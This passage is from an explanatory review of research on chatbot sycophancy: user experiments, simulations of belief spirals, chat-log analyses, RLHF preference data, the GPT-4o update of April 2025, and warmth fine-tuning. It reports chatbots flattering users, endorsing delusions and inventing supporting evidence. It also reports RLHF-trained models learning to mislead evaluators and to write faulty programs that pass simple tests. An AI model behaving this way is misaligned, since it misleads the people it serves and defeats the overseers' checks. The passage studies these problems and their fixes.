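| Certainty in other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap in confidence that the first leaning was right | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |

A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement, since there is no correct amount to give a stranger. The smaller errors on the seven tasks with a correct answer are better evidence that the chatbot helped. The 0.22 figure also comes partly from three tasks that offered only two options, where random changes of mind tend to bring the groups together. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of how certain people were, the narrowing fell to 0.13.

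### What extra sycophancy changed

With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments favoured the person's leaning, and the narrowing almost disappeared, so sycophancy did affect people. Conlon and Schwardmann emphasise that even with this version, people's choices were no further apart than without a chatbot.

It did leave people with opposite leanings 0.12 standard deviations more divided in their confidence about which side of a set threshold the right answer lay, for example whether to give more or less than $1.50. They also became more certain of their final choices than people who used the default chatbot, a difference that was significant for tasks without a correct answer. Yet their answers were no more accurate than those of default users, and possibly less so. Without the adjustments, the more sycophantic version reduced errors by a significant 0.10 standard deviations. With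 them, the reduction was 0.04, and the difference between the two chatbots was only suggestive (p = 0.09). More certainty with little or no extra accuracy is a milder form of what Batista and Griffiths predicted.

The researchers reproduce some of the conversations. In one task, three people each had $3 and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. One person who leaned towards giving little used the default chatbot, which agreed that holding back was tempting but added that everyone would end up with less if they all thought that way. It also calculated that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver. This person gave $1.61. Another person with the same leaning gave nothing after the more sycophantic version encouraged them to trust their instincts.

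People didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later task, although the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). These differences are tiny, and they don't show that people would prefer a chatbot less agreeable than the default, because the study didn't test one.

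Few experts expected these results. The researchers surveyed 249 people on the mailing lists of organisations for economics, decision research and human–computer interaction. While 84.7% correctly predicted that the default chatbot would be sycophantic, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices apart. Only six people predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that extra sycophancy would counteract that effect.

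Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies to check whether their chatbot was unusually mild. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the stronger version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, so it doesn't show whether some models become more agreeable during a conversation.

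### Why the two experiments give different answers

The chatbots in the two experiments supplied different information. In the number game, the chatbot's triples were the only new evidence people had, and people couldn't learn what was wrong with their rule from a triple that fit it. In the 30 decisions, the default chatbot could do calculations for people, and more than a third of its arguments went against their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that these opposing arguments had more influence because people were less likely to have thought of them already.

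Their data support the idea that content matters more than tone. Across conversations, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of people's final choices than how much the chatbot agreed with them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. The chatbot's arguments depended partly on what people wrote, so this comparison does not prove which feature changed people's minds.

The two studies used different comparison groups. Batista and Griffiths had no group that played without a chatbot. People did worse with the default chatbot than with random examples, but people inventing their own triples might have done no better than Wason's participants did. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with no advice, not with a neutral adviser. An agreeable chatbot may therefore be more useful than no advice but less useful than an unbiased source.

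Naveed and Fain compared four versions of a chatbot with different degrees of sycophancy and found little difference in people's final views. People changed their ratings in about 37% of policy discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version instructed to judge claims on their merits, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. The evidence that confidence losses differed across the four versions weakened after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

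In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise two emails using feedback from the same four versions. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. The tasks were simple, such as complaining about noisy neighbours, and an AI model graded the emails, so the study could have missed modest differences.

All these conversations were short. The median participant finished the entire number game in 5.4 minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann's chats lasted three minutes on average and contained about nine messages. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity or self-image. Studies by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts and by Rathje and colleagues on politics give some reason to think so, although they measured attitudes on questions with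 no agreed right answer.

### A model of long conversations

Some people have come to hold strange beliefs after weeks of talking to a chatbot. By early 2026, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had recorded almost 300 cases, including some in which people were convinced they had made a great mathematical discovery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user to see how agreement could lead to such beliefs.

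The simulated user starts out undecided about a claim, such as "vaccines are safe." A conversation has 100 rounds. In each one, the user voices an opinion chosen at random in proportion to their current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one.

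An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, π, from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

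Each report multiplies the user's odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, in favour of whichever answer it supports. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, an undecided user becomes more than 99% sure of the false answer after seeing 12 more reports for it than for the true one. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because the outcome depended entirely on which opinion the user voiced first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

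When Chandra and colleagues limited the chatbot to true evidence, spirals became less common but did not disappear. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so the chance that at least one of two pieces does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A user who keeps voicing the false belief will therefore get true but misleading support from a fully sycophantic chatbot 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial one. Over time, the false belief grows stronger at the 64% rate and weaker at the 40% rate. A chatbot that cites only accurate pages could mislead people in the same way.

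The researchers also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. This greatly reduced spirals, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the agreement became obvious and the user discounted it. True but selectively chosen evidence misled informed users more often than invented evidence did, probably because it was harder to detect.

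These results depend on some strong assumptions. The simulated user gets all their evidence from the chatbot. They also start out 50% sure of the false claim, but few people would begin that sure of a claim such as having overturned modern mathematics. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer without changing the overall pattern. They chose plausible settings rather than estimating them from real conversations, so the simulation shows how a spiral could happen but can't predict how many people will experience one.

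In the simulations, even the most sycophantic chatbot misled only half of the users, and initial scepticism reduced the risk. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* therefore overstates the result when it calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed" however sceptical the user is at first.

### Evidence from warnings and real chat logs

Experiments with warning labels suggest that knowing about sycophancy gives real people limited protection, as it did for the informed user in the simulation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot and made them less dependent on it. But when people discussed a personal conflict, the warnings did not meaningfully reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

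The best evidence on very long conversations comes from chat logs. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An AI model labelled 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers compared a statistical model in which chatbots only echoed people's delusions with one in which chatbots also influenced what people wrote next. The second model fitted the logs much better. A person's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer. The effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones lasted longest, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

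These patterns show that chatbot messages help to predict what people write next, but they don't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could affect both sides of the conversation. Most of the 19 people probably came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the logs are weak evidence about ordinary users. Human raters also disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a person's message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment could settle the question of cause but would be unethical.

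## Does training on user ratings reward these features?

People tend to vote for answers that are longer or have more citations, so training on their ratings can reward both features. It can also reward agreement, but less consistently. Raters often prefer a good correction to flattery, and some chatbots are sycophantic before any training on ratings.

### How a choice between two answers trains a chatbot

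Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample questions. In preference training, it learns from people's judgements of which answers are better.

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose between two answers to the same question. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much people would like it. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores those answers, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

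Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether the answer is correct, which is what the developer wants; whether a person with limited time approves of it; and the reward model's score, which imitates that approval. The chatbot is trained only to raise this score, so any mistake that people make consistently can pass into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

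Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. They can tell which is right in 30% of the pairs, and in the rest they pick the longer answer. If the right answer is longer in half the pairs, it wins 65% of all comparisons, while the longer answer wins 85%. When the wrong answer is longer, it wins 70% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will favour accuracy, but it will favour length more. The chatbot can raise its score on almost any question by writing more, even when it can't be more accurate.

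### What wins votes in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of votes on answers with citations. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations with 13 models on a public website. The 11,650 users, from 136 countries, asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side and could vote for one. They cast 12,652 votes.

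They analysed the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, s, and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which will win:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two equally strong chatbots, A and B, each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. To measure the effect of a feature such as length, the researchers added a term βx to the difference in strength. Here x is how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's, and β is a coefficient estimated from the votes. If β is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the chatbots' strengths alone.

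The size of a coefficient depends on how the researchers scaled x. They followed a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind Chatbot Arena, the voting site that hosted Search Arena:

x = normalised value of (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

Eight citations against four gives (8 − 4) ÷ (8 + 4), or 0.33, before normalising, and 80 against 40 gives the same value. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, although the post doesn't define the term. In that case, one unit of x is a typical gap between two answers, not one extra citation. The table's last column gives the chance that an answer one unit ahead would win if the two chatbots were otherwise equal.

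| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual questions only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This would make sense if voters rarely opened the links, and most people in other studies did not open them. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. There may have been too few of them to detect one, since cited pages rarely contradicted the claims in Google's AI Overviews.

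The results for types of citation are less certain than those for length and number of citations. The researchers could check whether citations supported the chatbot's claims in only about 800 conversations. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the citations, and people validated a subset of its labels. Some citations labelled "irrelevant" led to loosely related pages, or to pages from which the chatbot had inferred slightly too much, so a voter who opened them might not have objected.

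The analysis is also correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers that make more claims tend to be longer and have more citations of every kind, and people may vote for them because they cover more. The paper doesn't describe a control for length in the citation analysis. The researchers also didn't check which answers were correct, so the votes don't show how often people preferred a wrong answer. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance.

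Length also mattered on the main Chatbot Arena site, where most answers have no citations. LMSYS reported a coefficient of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for headings, bold text or lists. After it adjusted for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. In a later post, Arena added adjustments for emojis and emotional tone.

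These adjustments correct the ranking, but not a reward model that someone else trains on the raw votes. Training on usefulness ratings may carry a similar risk. In the 2023 audit of four AI search engines, the engines people rated most useful tended to have the least precise citations.

### Do raters prefer answers that agree?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether people preferred answers that agreed with the user, using data that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answers matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted from these features which answer people had preferred, and were right on 71.3% of the pairs they had set aside for testing.

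Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The effect of training a chatbot on this data would therefore depend on how often matching the user's beliefs conflicted with being truthful.

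Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. Crowd workers usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. These workers could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions. Someone who does hold one might be more likely to prefer the answer that agrees.

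The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Detail probably contributed to this result as much as agreement did, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but it still scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

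A newer analysis by Meta researchers, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests a weaker preference for agreement. To separate justified agreement from sycophancy, the researchers had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In validation tests, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

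They applied it to Anthropic's data, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
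| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is often appropriate.

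That conclusion fits Anthropic's data better than Chatbot Arena's, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena is also the only one of the three in which ordinary users rated answers to their own questions. Anthropic's crowd workers acted as if they had written the requests. Ratings from real users may therefore reward unwarranted approval more than the averages suggest, at least on personal and moral questions.

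Even so, users don't always prefer more agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the default one. In Community Alignment, raters chose the single most agreeable of four answers only 5.3% of the time.

### Does preference training make chatbots more sycophantic?

Training a chatbot on data that favours a feature doesn't always make that feature more common. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects on sycophancy when they used the Claude 2 reward model to select answers or train a chatbot. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made it less common for the chatbot to adopt an answer the user had suggested or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot repeated the user's mistakes more often and more often tailored its feedback to whether the user liked a piece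 of work. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, matched users' stated opinions, and flattered users who asked for advice or described a conflict. The table shows sycophancy scores, in percent, before and after preference training.

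| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Matching opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social flattery | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Much larger changes came earlier in training. For example, Tülu 3's score for social flattery rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning. One large increase came later, with OLMo 3 matching users' opinions 11.7 points more often after a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

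Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside each model that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training examples triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference-training examples triggered it to a similar degree on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The preferred answers triggered it more than the rejected ones in all three models, so the preference data pushed towards sycophancy, even though the test scores often didn't rise.

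These results are evidence against ratings being the main cause, but ratings may still contribute. The models have only three to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may behave differently. Much of the fine-tuning text also came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have learned to agree by imitating chatbots that had learned it from ratings. Yang and colleagues made a first check by scoring a collection of human preferences, which triggered the pattern less than either kind of training data did, but this couldn't show how preference training had affected the commercial models.

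Training doesn't necessarily stop rewarding agreement when AI judges replace human raters, as they now do in some of many developers' training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade answers for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, then used the grades to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when it was trained with grading instructions that played those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to favour sycophancy. When they chose qualities at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

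### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval teaches a model to hide its errors. They had small language models answer questions about a long story, with an argument for each answer, and write computer programs. For the questions, they trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people tend to run.

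Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students were then paid to judge the results, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They approved of the trained models' work more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, although it was barely more likely to be correct. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was based on judgements of arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was based on Chatbot Arena. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed people's tests.

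Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In a post with the same title on the web forum LessWrong, they explain that the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model trained on such examples can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to be persuasive instead.

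Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and reran it with a newer model. They found no evidence that the training taught the model to mislead. They didn't rerun the other two versions, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study is best read as showing what can happen when a model can't find the right answer but is still rewarded for sounding right.

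### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

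Short-term user approval helped to shape the update and also influenced the decision to release it. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

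This is the closest thing to direct evidence that ordinary users' ratings can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and had changed several things at once. Its account doesn't include results for a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it doesn't show how much that signal contributed.

### Training a chatbot to be warm

Developers can also train directly for qualities that users tend to like, such as warmth, without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten pairs.

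Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these figures. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

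The drop in accuracy seems to come from warmth. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. A developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem, much as OpenAI did with its update.

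Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. This matters when comparing these results with experiments on users, because researchers in those experiments usually make chatbots warm or sycophantic through instructions. A chatbot trained to be warm may also make more mistakes, and its warmth may make them harder for users to notice.

### What developers have changed

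After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase. In its first statement, the company had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities.

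Other fixes are possible at the rating stage. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model's results less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking that the training data doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed. If Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy begins, developers will also have to clean up the examples they use for fine-tuning.

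It isn't clear that such measures have made chatbots less sycophantic overall, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in models' first replies since 2024.

Personalisation may also undermine these efforts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 3,298 prepared messages from invented users to 14 models, with and without background information. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when the conversation belonged to a different user. A long analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Tests that start each conversation from scratch may therefore understate how sycophantic a chatbot is with its regular users.
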